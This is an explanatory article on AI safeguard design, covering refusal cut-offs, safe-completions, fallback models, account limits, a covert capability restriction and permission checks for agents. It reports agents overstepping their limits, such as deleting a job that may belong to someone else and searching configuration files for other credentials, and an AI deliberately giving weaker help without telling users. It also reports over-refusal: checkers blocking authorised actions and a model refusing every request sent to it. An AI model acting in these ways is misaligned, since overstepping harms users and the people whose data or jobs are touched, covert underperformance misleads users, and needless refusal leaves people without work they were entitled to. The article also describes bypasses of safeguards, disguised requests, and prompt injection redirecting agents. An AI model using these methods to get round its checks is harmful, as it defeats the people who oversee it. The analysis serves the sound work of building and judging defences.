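Restricting beats denying when (1 − p)bB > phH, which gives:

p/(1 − p) < bB / (hH)

Restriction is the best choice between these two limits, so it can be best only if the first limit is lower than the second. That requires (1 − b)/(1 − h) < b/h, which simplifies to h < b, meaning that restriction has to remove a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. If a vague answer frustrates honest users more than it hinders attackers, either full help or refusal is always at least as good.

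Suppose B = 1, H = 1,000, b = 0.8 and h = 0.1. The limits on the odds are then 0.2/900 (about 0.00022) and 0.8/100 (0.008). Odds this small are almost equal to probabilities, so the system should allow requests with less than about a 0.02 per cent chance of being harmful, restrict those up to about 0.8 per cent, and deny the rest. The table gives the expected value of each decision at four probabilities.

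| Chance that the request is harmful | Allow | Restrict | Deny | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0 | Allow |
| 0.05% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | Restrict |
| 0.5% | −4.0 | 0.30 | 0 | Restrict |
| 2% | −19.0 | −1.2 | 0 | Deny |

If the system could only allow or deny, the cut-off would be at odds of B/H, or about 0.1 per cent. Adding restriction reduces refusals, as people usually point out, because requests between 0.1 and 0.8 per cent get partial help instead. But a deployer who follows this calculation will also restrict requests between 0.02 and 0.1 per cent, which the system used to answer in full.

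The limits depend heavily on the form of restriction. A warning that keeps 99 per cent of the benefit and 95 per cent of the harm is the best choice only when the chance of harm is between about 0.02 and 0.1 per cent, so it replaces almost no refusals. A very general answer that keeps a fifth of the benefit and a thousandth of the harm is better than refusal until the chance of harm reaches about 17 per cent. A system with several forms of restriction could use more severe ones as the chance of harm rises.

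### Scores that aren't probabilities

These cut-offs work only if the classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 1 per cent of the requests it scores at 0.01 are harmful. The phishing test in *TypedBench* (2026) treats a missed attack as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so the system should flag any email with more than a 1 in 21, or 4.8 per cent, chance of being an attack. One poorly calibrated model scored nearly all legitimate email above that threshold, and the rule flagged 498 of 500 messages.

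Poor calibration does more harm as the stakes rise. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested when a system should act by itself and when it should ask for a review. When a wrong action was counted as ten times as bad as a review, one poorly calibrated model had a loss of 0.99 per item, which fell to 0.79 after a standard correction to its scores. When a wrong action was counted as a hundred times as bad, the correction reduced the loss from 3.04 to 1.28.

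With some classifiers, a deployer can change very few decisions by moving the cut-off score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8 per cent of the scores from a guard model that reasons before answering were at zero or one, so moving the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 would have almost no effect.

A cut-off of 0.02 per cent is very hard to check, even with a good classifier. Among 10,000 requests whose true probability of being harmful is 0.02 per cent, only about two are harmful, so a developer would have to label a very large sample to tell 0.02 per cent from 0.05 per cent. In practice, developers mostly try several cut-offs on labelled examples and compare the errors.

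### Middle outcomes in tests

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) describes two ways to turn a score into a decision. The scores come from Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for a question the developer writes. Jev screened 970 requests to a small Qwen model, 720 of them labelled harmful. One setup blocked every request that scored 0.5 or more. The other allowed requests that scored below 0.3 and blocked those that scored 0.9 or more. For requests in between, the Qwen model answered and Jev then checked the answer.

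| Setup | Harmful requests answered | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| One cut-off | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Two cut-offs and a check on the answer | 5.6% | 4.0% |

The setup with two cut-offs refused fewer benign requests, but a single cut-off at a higher score would also do that. Cognetti and Krishnamachari compared the designs at equal rates of benign refusal and found that the extra check brought only a modest gain, which didn't appear consistently on requests not used for tuning.

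Their counts help explain why. The check on the answer released 37 of the 43 benign answers it examined, but also 29 of the 36 answers to harmful requests. If every released answer counts in full, *b* is 0.86 and *h* is 0.81, so this form of restriction barely meets the condition that *h* be smaller than *b*. With H at 1,000, it would be the best choice only between about 0.07 and 0.11 per cent. Jev received the answer without the question, which probably made the check harder.

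Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested a middle outcome that failed for the opposite reason. Their systems looked for prompt injections and sent uncertain inputs to GPT-5.5 for a final decision. To miss no more than 1 per cent of attacks, each system had to send over 91.8 per cent of inputs to the reviewer, and it still blocked 41 to 46 per cent of benign inputs. Lan and colleagues had set the reviewer to avoid missing attacks. With that setting, it had blocked 98.6 per cent of benign inputs in an earlier calibration test, so sending an input to it was little better than refusing that input after a delay.

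Lan and colleagues set example penalties of 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a missed attack and 0.5 for a review. With those penalties, the systems averaged between 1.35 and 1.39 per input. Blocking everything would have averaged only 0.12, because 88 per cent of the test inputs were attacks. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, blocking everything would average about 1 per input and allowing everything only 0.01. Cut-offs tuned on a test made up mostly of attacks can therefore be badly wrong for ordinary traffic.

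Another design lets the deployer adjust a single threshold. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) trains a guard model that assigns probabilities to three decisions about an agent's action: execute, ask and refuse. If refuse is the most probable, the system refuses. Otherwise, it executes if *p*(execute) / (*p*(execute) + *p*(ask)) reaches the threshold and asks if it doesn't. A hospital can set a high threshold and a personal notes app a low one without retraining the model or changing which actions the system refuses.

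Keeping refusals fixed prevents a careless deployer from tuning them away, but it departs from Elkan's principle. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 36 per cent to execute, 30 per cent to ask and 34 per cent to refuse. At a threshold of 0.5, the system executes the action despite the 34 per cent probability for refusal, which is far too much risk if the action could do serious damage.

### What the calculation leaves out

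Nobody knows *H* very accurately, and the decision can depend entirely on it. With the same *b* and *h* as in the worked example, the system should allow a request with a 0.1 per cent chance of harm if *H* is 100, restrict it if *H* is 1,000, and deny it if *H* is 10,000. Rare disasters account for most of the average harm. If a harmful answer has a 90 per cent chance of causing 100 points of harm and a 10 per cent chance of causing 100,000, the expected harm is 10,090, so the system should deny the request even though the harm would usually be small.

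The calculation also treats each request separately, but attempts are often correlated because attackers can reuse a wording that works. Restricting answers has a similar problem, since ten partial answers that each reveal a different tenth of a dangerous procedure may together reveal all of it.

Users also adapt. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) warns that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, which raises *p* for requests that used to be safe.

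*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human reviewers who become less reliable as a system sends them more cases. If a tired pharmacist approves every order, *h* rises to nearly 1, so a cut-off that looked right when she had five orders a day may be wrong when she has 200.

### Anthropic's safety margin as a moved cut-off

In these terms, Anthropic's safety margin is a lower cut-off for allowing a request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to be allowed.

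The calculation supports the wide margin on Fable 5 for two reasons. Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so *H* is high. Users also lose less from a mistaken block, because fallback lets a less capable Claude model answer them. If fallback raised *b* from 0.8 to 0.95 in the worked example, the cut-off for full help would drop to a quarter, which would justify restricting a larger number of harmless requests.

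Anthropic's further reason, which the calculation doesn't include, is that attackers can manipulate the score. If a disguise makes a request look ten times less likely to be harmful, a request that should score 0.8 per cent scores 0.08 per cent, and only a system with a cut-off below that will still catch it. With a wide margin, a weak disguise only moves the request into the band of probably harmless requests.

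Anthropic puts the best-known bypass of Fable 5 in this class. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same. Even so, the US government imposed export controls after learning of the researchers' report, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. For a company in this position, the consequences of a miss evidently include the government's reaction as well as the direct harm.

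In biology, Anthropic began with an even wider margin and blocked almost every question. It reasoned that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. To achieve the 85 per cent cut in fallbacks in August, Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules to describe benign uses in detail and retrained it. This helped the classifier distinguish benign requests from harmful ones, rather than simply moving the cut-off and letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally catches harmful requests and dual-use research, but the 85 per cent figure doesn't show how many more it misses.

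### Strict and loose readings of "controversial"

Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which a deployer can treat as safe or unsafe. Strict mode counts these items as unsafe and loose mode counts them as safe, so switching modes moves the cut-off in one large step. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores for both modes on seven public sets of English requests. These are the scores for the largest model.

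| Test set | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |

When "controversial" counts as safe, the same model with the same labels scores about 14 points higher on ToxicChat and about 15 points lower on Aegis. The people who labelled Aegis evidently followed a stricter policy. A classifier can therefore score low on one of these sets because it follows a different policy, rather than because it misunderstands the requests.

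Qwen3Guard's headline average of 90.0 on English requests uses the better mode for each test set. A deployer has to choose one mode before seeing the traffic, which gives an average of 86.2 for strict or 86.3 for loose. PolyGuard, an older guard model with only one mode, averages 87.0 on the same sets, so Qwen3Guard's advantage depends on choosing the right mode for each policy.

The extra label is still useful to a deployer who knows its own policy. Qwen trained a medium-sized version without the label, which scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis. The same-sized version with the label scored 80.9 on ToxicChat in loose mode and 90.9 on Aegis in strict mode.

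The choice of mode matters much less for answers, where the largest gap for the biggest model was about six points. Qwen suggests that the test sets reflect different attitudes to risk. Some label borderline requests as safe, on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, while others label them as unsafe so that they are stopped before the model can answer. A deployer that also checks answers has more reason to use loose mode for requests. It can compare both modes on a few hundred of its own labelled requests before deciding. It could also restrict controversial requests instead of allowing or denying them all, though test sets with only two labels can't measure how well that works.

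## What can a system do short of refusing?

Restricting a request is worthwhile only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit, and restrictions differ widely in what they remove.

| Form | What a wrongdoer loses | What an honest user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-completion | The details needed to act | The same details |
| Fallback | The strongest model's skill | The same skill, often for the rest of the conversation |
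| Extra checks | Time, and the answer if a check finds a violation | Time |
| Account-level limit | The chance to keep trying | Sometimes all use of a model, even for harmless work |
| Hidden restriction | Good answers, and any hint about which wording to change | Good answers, and any way of knowing why they are bad |

### Safe-completion

A safe-completion gives as much help as the policy permits without the harmful detail. OpenAI used to train its models to judge the request and either comply fully or refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that replaced this in GPT-5 and uses a question about fireworks to show what was wrong with the old one.

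o3, an older OpenAI model trained to refuse, was given two versions of a request for the electrical specifications needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away, and for the chance of a misfire. The first read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it with calculations and a parts list. The second began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", and o3 replied in one sentence that it couldn't help. The information was equally dangerous both times, so a bomber could have got it by wording the request technically, while a professional who asked bluntly would have been refused.

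GPT-5 declined to give the figures even for the technical version of the question. It referred the user to the safety standards for firework displays and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered a checklist of questions for suppliers and a circuit formula with symbols in place of numbers. A professional can fill in the formula from the data sheet, while someone without a proper supplier has a harder time, though a determined person might find the same data sheet.

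OpenAI trains this behaviour in two stages:

1. A model receives a request together with the written policy for its category. It chooses between a direct answer, a safe-completion, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. OpenAI discards the unsafe answers and trains the new model on the rest, with the policy removed from the request, so that the new model learns to apply the policy from memory.
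2. The new model then answers more requests, and two scoring models rate each answer from 0 to 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*). The reward is the product of the two scores: r = h × s.

A fully compliant answer gets a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline answer gets a score in between. An answer can be scored as helpful for doing the task, or indirectly for explaining a refusal clearly and offering a safer alternative. The example below uses invented scores for four possible answers to the fireworks question.

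| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General principles and a pointer to the data sheet | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| The same, plus several of the figures | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If OpenAI added the scores instead of multiplying them, the full specifications would score 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would barely favor one over the other. Multiplication gives a seriously unsafe answer a score of zero, however useful it is. It also gives a bare refusal a score near zero, which pushes the model toward saying something useful that is also safe.

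The formula is weaker near the policy boundary, where a model can gain by breaking the policy slightly. An answer that scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety gets a total score of 0.72, higher than the fully compliant answer in the table. This may explain why, in a controlled comparison in the paper, the safe-completion model did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe.

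OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing at the same time. The policy now depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, rather than on whether the user is seeking advice or instructions. The model can now describe in broad terms how car thieves commonly work. But if the user states a harmful plan, such as blowing up a building, the model should refuse even general information it would otherwise give.

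### How GPT-5 compared with o3

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. They compared GPT-5 in its thinking mode with o3, and compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. A model sorted the requests by apparent intent, based only on their wording.

| Apparent intent | Safety, GPT-5 against o3 | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness of safe answers, controlled pair (scale of 1 to 4) |
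|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Smaller gain | About the same | Small gain |
| Dual use | 9 points better | Better | Small gain |
| Malicious | 10 points better | About the same | Gain of more than 1 point |

GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides its safety training, so the controlled pair of models is better evidence about the method. In that pair, safety improved on dual-use requests, where the method was supposed to help most, and hardly changed on other requests.

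Most of the large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests need not involve any help with the crime, because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 and an answer that only offers safety education 2. The sorting model also leaned towards caution and labelled some arguably dual-use requests malicious, so some of the people who got more help probably meant no harm.

Safe-completion also made the remaining failures less serious. On 620 requests related to biological risk, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. Models graded these answers, but people who had not read OpenAI's policy broadly agreed with the models when judging answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 per cent of GPT-5's answers safe and 85 per cent of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56 per cent of comparisons and o3 in 32 per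 cent. For the controlled pair, the safety ratings were 90 and 87 per cent, so much of the benefit was again extra help rather than extra safety.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more mixed results for the faster GPT-5 model, which doesn't reason at length. It did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for illicit advice, which OpenAI credits to safe-completions, but significantly worse on threatening hate and on sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers judged the latter violations to be of low severity. One possible explanation for the mixed results is that leaving out details works well for instructions, while a hateful threat has no harmless general version.

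More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at safely completing unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals. SecureBio had found that Astra refused a larger share of benign requests than Sol, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because SecureBio tested only biology, with OpenAI's safeguards switched off. OpenAI still counts refusal as success on a set of cybersecurity requests written to get round the model's training. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them and Sol 59 per cent.

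### Fallback on Claude models

Safe-completion relies on the strongest model to leave out the right details, whereas fallback sends the request to a different model. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, flagged requests in cybersecurity and biology went to Claude Opus 4.8. Which model receives a flagged request now depends on the subject and on the model the user chose.

| Flagged subject | From Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
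|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Frontier language-model development | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the safeguards depend on each model's abilities. Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long biological research projects, so Anthropic lets it answer biology questions under safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8. In cybersecurity, Opus 5 has its own restrictions on writing exploits and penetration testing. If Fable 5's flagged cybersecurity requests went to Opus 5, they would often trigger a second fallback, which is presumably why they go straight to Opus 4.8.

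Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 shows how much capability a system can withhold by handing requests to a weaker model. Fable 5's classifiers pass cybersecurity work to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 scores about the same as that model on cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without the extra safeguards, scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development.

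An attacker can use Opus 4.8 directly, so refusing a request on Fable wouldn't keep Opus 4.8's answer from anyone. Falling back to Opus 4.8 instead of refusing therefore gives honest users an answer with almost no loss of safety. This argument depends on the weaker model being publicly available with safeguards that suit it. Opus 4.8 can still refuse the request itself.

Anthropic's apps notify the user when the model has switched and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Anthropic suggests editing the flagged message before switching back, because it is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a block pauses the conversation and they decide what to do.

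Developers who switch on fallback in the API, the interface for other software, can accept the model Anthropic recommends for each category or list up to three models to try in order. Anthropic describes some consequences that a developer might not expect:

- Only a classifier's block triggers the fallback. If the fallback model is overloaded, the user gets the original refusal, so an application can start refusing more requests at busy times.
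- If the classifier interrupts a streaming answer, the weaker model continues from the text already written. The finished answer then comes from two models, with a marker where one takes over.
- For about an hour after a fallback, later requests in that conversation usually go straight to the weaker model. This saves the cost of repeated blocks, but a harmless follow-up question gets the weaker model too.

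Anthropic also charges for some requests that a classifier blocks before the model writes anything. The customer pays if the subject is biology, frontier model development or reasoning extraction, but not if it is cybersecurity. Anthropic does this to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it chose these three categories because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

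The charge for a blocked query is probably a modest deterrent. Testers of Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers made about 53,000 queries for each high-risk attack they found. If each query were blocked at a cost of one cent, finding one such attack would cost about $530, which might put off a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. A biologist whose harmless question triggers the classifier also pays this charge, plus the price of the fallback model's answer, but Anthropic credits part of the cost of loading the conversation into the second model.

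### Why extracting Claude's reasoning gets no fallback

Anthropic blocks attempts to extract Claude's internal reasoning because other companies can use it for distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. It attributes a separate campaign of more than 13 million exchanges, aimed at programming and tool use, to another Chinese company, MiniMax.

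Fallback would probably do little to prevent distillation. An exploit that Opus 4.8 can write is less dangerous than one that only Fable can write, but a competitor could train on either model's reasoning. The newest model is still more useful to distillers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Fallback would therefore make the data they collect less useful, but it wouldn't stop them from collecting it.

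Ordinary prompts can trigger the block, since many tell a model to write its thinking in a marked section before it answers or to fill in a field called "reasoning". The instruction may be in a tool description that the user never sees. Retrying on another model isn't recommended, so the developer has to find the instruction and change it. Anthropic still allows requests for a short explanation, for the evidence behind a result or for a summary of the model's actions, so a user should be able to ask "why did you do that?" without triggering the block. Developers can also read a summarised version of the model's thinking.

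### Rerouting and extra checks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar fallback in Codex, where classifiers sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a model less capable in cybersecurity. Affected accounts could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the verified-access programme. At first, only a test version of Codex's command-line program notified users of the switch, although the developer's request logs showed which model had answered.

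For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes a different procedure for certain models. The user may see a message saying that the request needs additional safety checks, which can take extra time, and offering to retry it on a faster but possibly less capable model. The message doesn't name that model, so these requests may no longer go to GPT-5.2.

Unlike automatic fallback, this lets honest users choose to wait for the stronger model if they have a hard problem, or use the weaker one if they're in a hurry. The delay alone does little to stop a patient attacker, so the protection depends on how accurate the extra check is.

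With Astra, the result of a flag also depends on where the user is working. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could mistakenly slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT and Codex users may be able to review the flagged action, but a task run through the API stops, so a mistaken flag can lose a whole night of automated work.

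### Account-level limits

Account-level limits make it riskier to keep rewording a blocked request, because they depend on the user's history as well as the latest request. OpenAI applies them to API models that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity risk. When suspicious activity exceeds a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to those models, and further requests return an error that mentions its cyber policy. OpenAI doesn't publish the threshold, which makes it harder for attackers to stay just below it, but also for honest customers to know how close they are.

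With per-user identifiers, OpenAI can suspend one person instead of the whole organisation, though only after warnings and a review by a person. Counting flags by person can also prevent suspensions when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose that 200 employees each send 100 harmless requests a week, the classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000, its errors are independent, and five flags in a week trigger a suspension. If OpenAI counted all the flags together, the company would average 20 a week and lose access almost every week. If it counted them by person, each employee would average 0.1 a week and have less than a one in ten million chance of reaching five.

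Some customers have an agreement that OpenAI won't retain their data. For them, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, presumably because it has less stored data to review afterwards. The block can come partway through a streaming answer.

These limits are much less selective than safe-completion or fallback. A programmer who loses access over some security tests also loses the model for every other task. During the GPT-5.3-Codex period, OpenAI said it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. For Astra, however, it has added a milder account-level measure. The model refuses a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts assessed as higher risk, but those accounts can still use it for other work. Anthropic is also weighing account trust signals as it refines the safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

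### The hidden restriction on Claude Fable 5

Users can usually notice each of these measures, but when Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it included one restriction that users weren't meant to notice. If a classifier detected work on frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, Fable still answered but, by design, gave less effective help.

Anthropic named three ways it could do this: change the model's instructions, add numbers to its internal activations to shift its behaviour, or use a small set of specially trained extra weights. It worried that Claude would help other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's own without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the company expected some developers to ignore them.

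Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic described the limits in a paragraph of the 319-page system card and that criticism began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing research access in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could keep using its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

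*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) is by a small developer who trains his own models to rank results in a travel app, as many ordinary software firms now do. He points out that if Claude gave him bad advice about them, he couldn't tell whether it had made a mistake, his problem had no solution or the hidden restriction had been applied. If Claude visibly refused, he would at least know to look elsewhere.

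Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who shared Ready's post, this traffic was concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1 per cent of all traffic, the restriction would have weakened the responses to 30 per cent of their requests. The real share was probably lower, since companies that build AI tend to use Claude heavily.

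Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". In a statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), it explained that people can probe a visible safeguard by changing their wording until the notice disappears, and that making a classifier robust to this takes time. A hidden safeguard gives them no such signal, so Anthropic could target it more narrowly, release the model sooner and expect very few false positives. It told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

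The number of false positives is a poor measure of this trade-off because a hidden one can do far more damage than a visible one. Suppose a programmer loses two minutes rewording a request after a visible mistake, but three hours looking for an error in the wrong place after a hidden one. Even if a classifier that intervened visibly made ten times as many mistakes, it would waste 20 minutes for every three hours wasted by one that intervened covertly. Users can also report mistakes they can see, which helps the developer correct the classifier.

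The rise in false positives may also have been temporary. Anthropic began openly redirecting flagged requests to Opus 4.8 that week, and by September frontier model development was one of the three categories in which it measured its lowest false-positive rates. Anthropic hasn't published the rates, so outsiders can't compare them with those of the hidden version. It has since applied a similar visible safeguard to Opus 5.5. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

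Visible fallback also matters to people who test models. Inspect, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), can retry a refused request on another Claude model. Inspect records which model produced each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, so a tester can separate Fable's results from those of Opus. Under the hidden restriction, a tester measuring Fable's skill at AI research could have recorded a deliberately weakened answer as the best the model could do.

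## What changes when an agent takes actions?

When a model only answers questions, a person still has to act on what it writes. An agent sends the email or deletes the file itself, so a mistaken decision can cause harm before anyone reads the agent's output.

### Why the opening request isn't enough

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, describes a user who asks an agent to summarise third-quarter sales for company leadership. A classifier would rightly label that request harmless. The agent then queries the customer database and prepares to email customer data to an address outside the company. Policy permits the agent to query databases and send email, so each action looks acceptable on its own, but together they would leak personal data.

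An agent might take a dangerous action even when the user means no harm, and Anthropic lists four reasons why. A prompt injection can redirect the agent. The agent can misjudge what an action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. It can be overeager and pursue the user's goal by means the user wouldn't approve of. Or it could have a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice.

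An agent's overeager actions are hard to predict from the user's request. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. In another, an agent got a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials.

### Allow, ask or deny

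A system therefore has to decide about each action just before the agent takes it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calls the usual arrangement an approval gate. Deny rules apply first, and nothing overrides them. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and a person decides on the rest. The paper sorts actions by reversibility (whether someone can undo them) and impact (how much damage a mistake would do). For the invented pharmacy's agent, the result might look like this.

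| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Low impact | Draft a shelf label: allow | Tell a customer that an order is ready: allow |
| High impact | Suspend the standing order for insulin: ask | Erase the year's prescription records: deny |

How an action is classified can depend on the circumstances. A command that resets a folder of code to its last saved version destroys any unsaved work, but does nothing if everything is saved. Anthropic now gives Claude Code's classifier the folder's current status before such a command runs. The classifier is also told whether an upload's destination is public or private, because an upload that is routine to a private destination can be a leak to a public one.

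*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform with a simple version of the gate. Agents can read logs and documentation, and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders, without asking. They must ask before they submit a workflow or write anywhere else in the user's home folder. The developers added the home folder rule after some experience with the system. An agent's configuration is stored in that folder, so a small edit could change what the agent may do without asking.

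### AARM: decisions that depend on the session

Fixed rules for single actions wouldn't stop the email in Errico's example. Errico's AARM, published in February 2026, is an open specification for systems that evaluate each action in the context of the whole session. Such a system records the user's original request, the agent's earlier actions, their results, and how sensitive the data was. It is designed to work even if the model is compromised.

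Some actions, such as deleting a production database, are forbidden in every context. For others, the context can change the decision in three ways:

- **Context-dependent deny.** Policy permits the action, but the session counts against it. In the sales example, the system blocks the email because the agent has just read customers' personal data and the recipient is outside the company.
- **Context-dependent allow.** Policy would normally deny the action, but the session supports it. An agent tries to delete database records, which looks dangerous, but the user asked it to "clean up my test data from yesterday" and owns those records. The system allows the deletion or asks the user to confirm it.
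- **Context-dependent defer.** The session doesn't contain enough information, or the information conflicts. An agent starts replacing login credentials outside the usual maintenance hours, after an ambiguous request and with no earlier steps that explain it. The system suspends the action until it learns more or a person decides.

The system may be able to resolve a deferred decision without a person, for example by waiting for another tool's result. Until then, it has to keep track of the suspended action and preserve its order relative to other actions.

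Such rules can still be too crude. Errico's sample rule denies any email to an outside address once the session has accessed personal data. It would always stop a customer-service agent from emailing a customer after looking up their late parcel.

Errico set out to define what such a system must do, so AARM comes with compliance tests instead of results from a working system. A tester writes a deny rule, submits a matching action, and checks that the action doesn't run and that the system records the denial. This shows that the system enforces its decisions, but not that the decisions are right. The specification is also inconsistent about failing open. One requirement rules out any mode that bypasses the policy check, but the description of one architecture allows failing open and only recommends against it.

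### Limits that nobody stated

Tests of three coding agents give some evidence of how well automatic permission checkers judge actions in context. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The test specified which objects the agent was allowed to change in each task, and an action on anything else was out of scope. The checkers approved 54 per cent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80 per cent in Qwen Code and 93 per cent in Codex.

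The checkers also blocked authorised actions. Claude Code's checker blocked 46 per cent of out-of-scope actions and 37 per cent of authorised ones. With only 24 out-of-scope actions, that difference could easily be chance.

Missing information explains most of the errors. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets, but didn't mention that it should delete only the user's own. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that was in neither the request nor the tools' output. Yang and colleagues then stated the permitted environment, owner and component in each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

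| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | Scope stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | Scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests differ from the first run because the checkers don't always make the same decision twice. On the same 24 actions, Claude Code's checker made 13, 10 and 16 mistakes in three runs. The improvement is a best case, since the added statements contained the rules that defined the right answers.

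More context didn't help the checkers much unless the user had also stated the scope of the task. Across ten model settings, they missed 58 per cent of out-of-scope actions with the usual information and 62 per cent when they also received the tools' outputs. When the requests stated the scope, adding the outputs cut misses from 9 to 2 per cent. This is a problem for AARM's approach, because a session record can show that a file belongs to a colleague but not whether the user was entitled to delete it. Stating the scope also improved the agents' own behaviour, and none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 reruns.

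OpenAI tells API developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to check each tool call against the approved scope. Developers should deny unauthorised calls, pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them, and block any action that needs review when none is available. OpenAI also recommends audit logs, as well as separate limits on file and network access that still apply if the check is wrong.

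A checker that fails closed, meaning it blocks an action when it can't reach a verdict, can look better than it is. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's checker a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, its misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But Opus refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, the checker wrongly blocked 134 of 224 authorised actions, up from 23.

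### Approval fatigue

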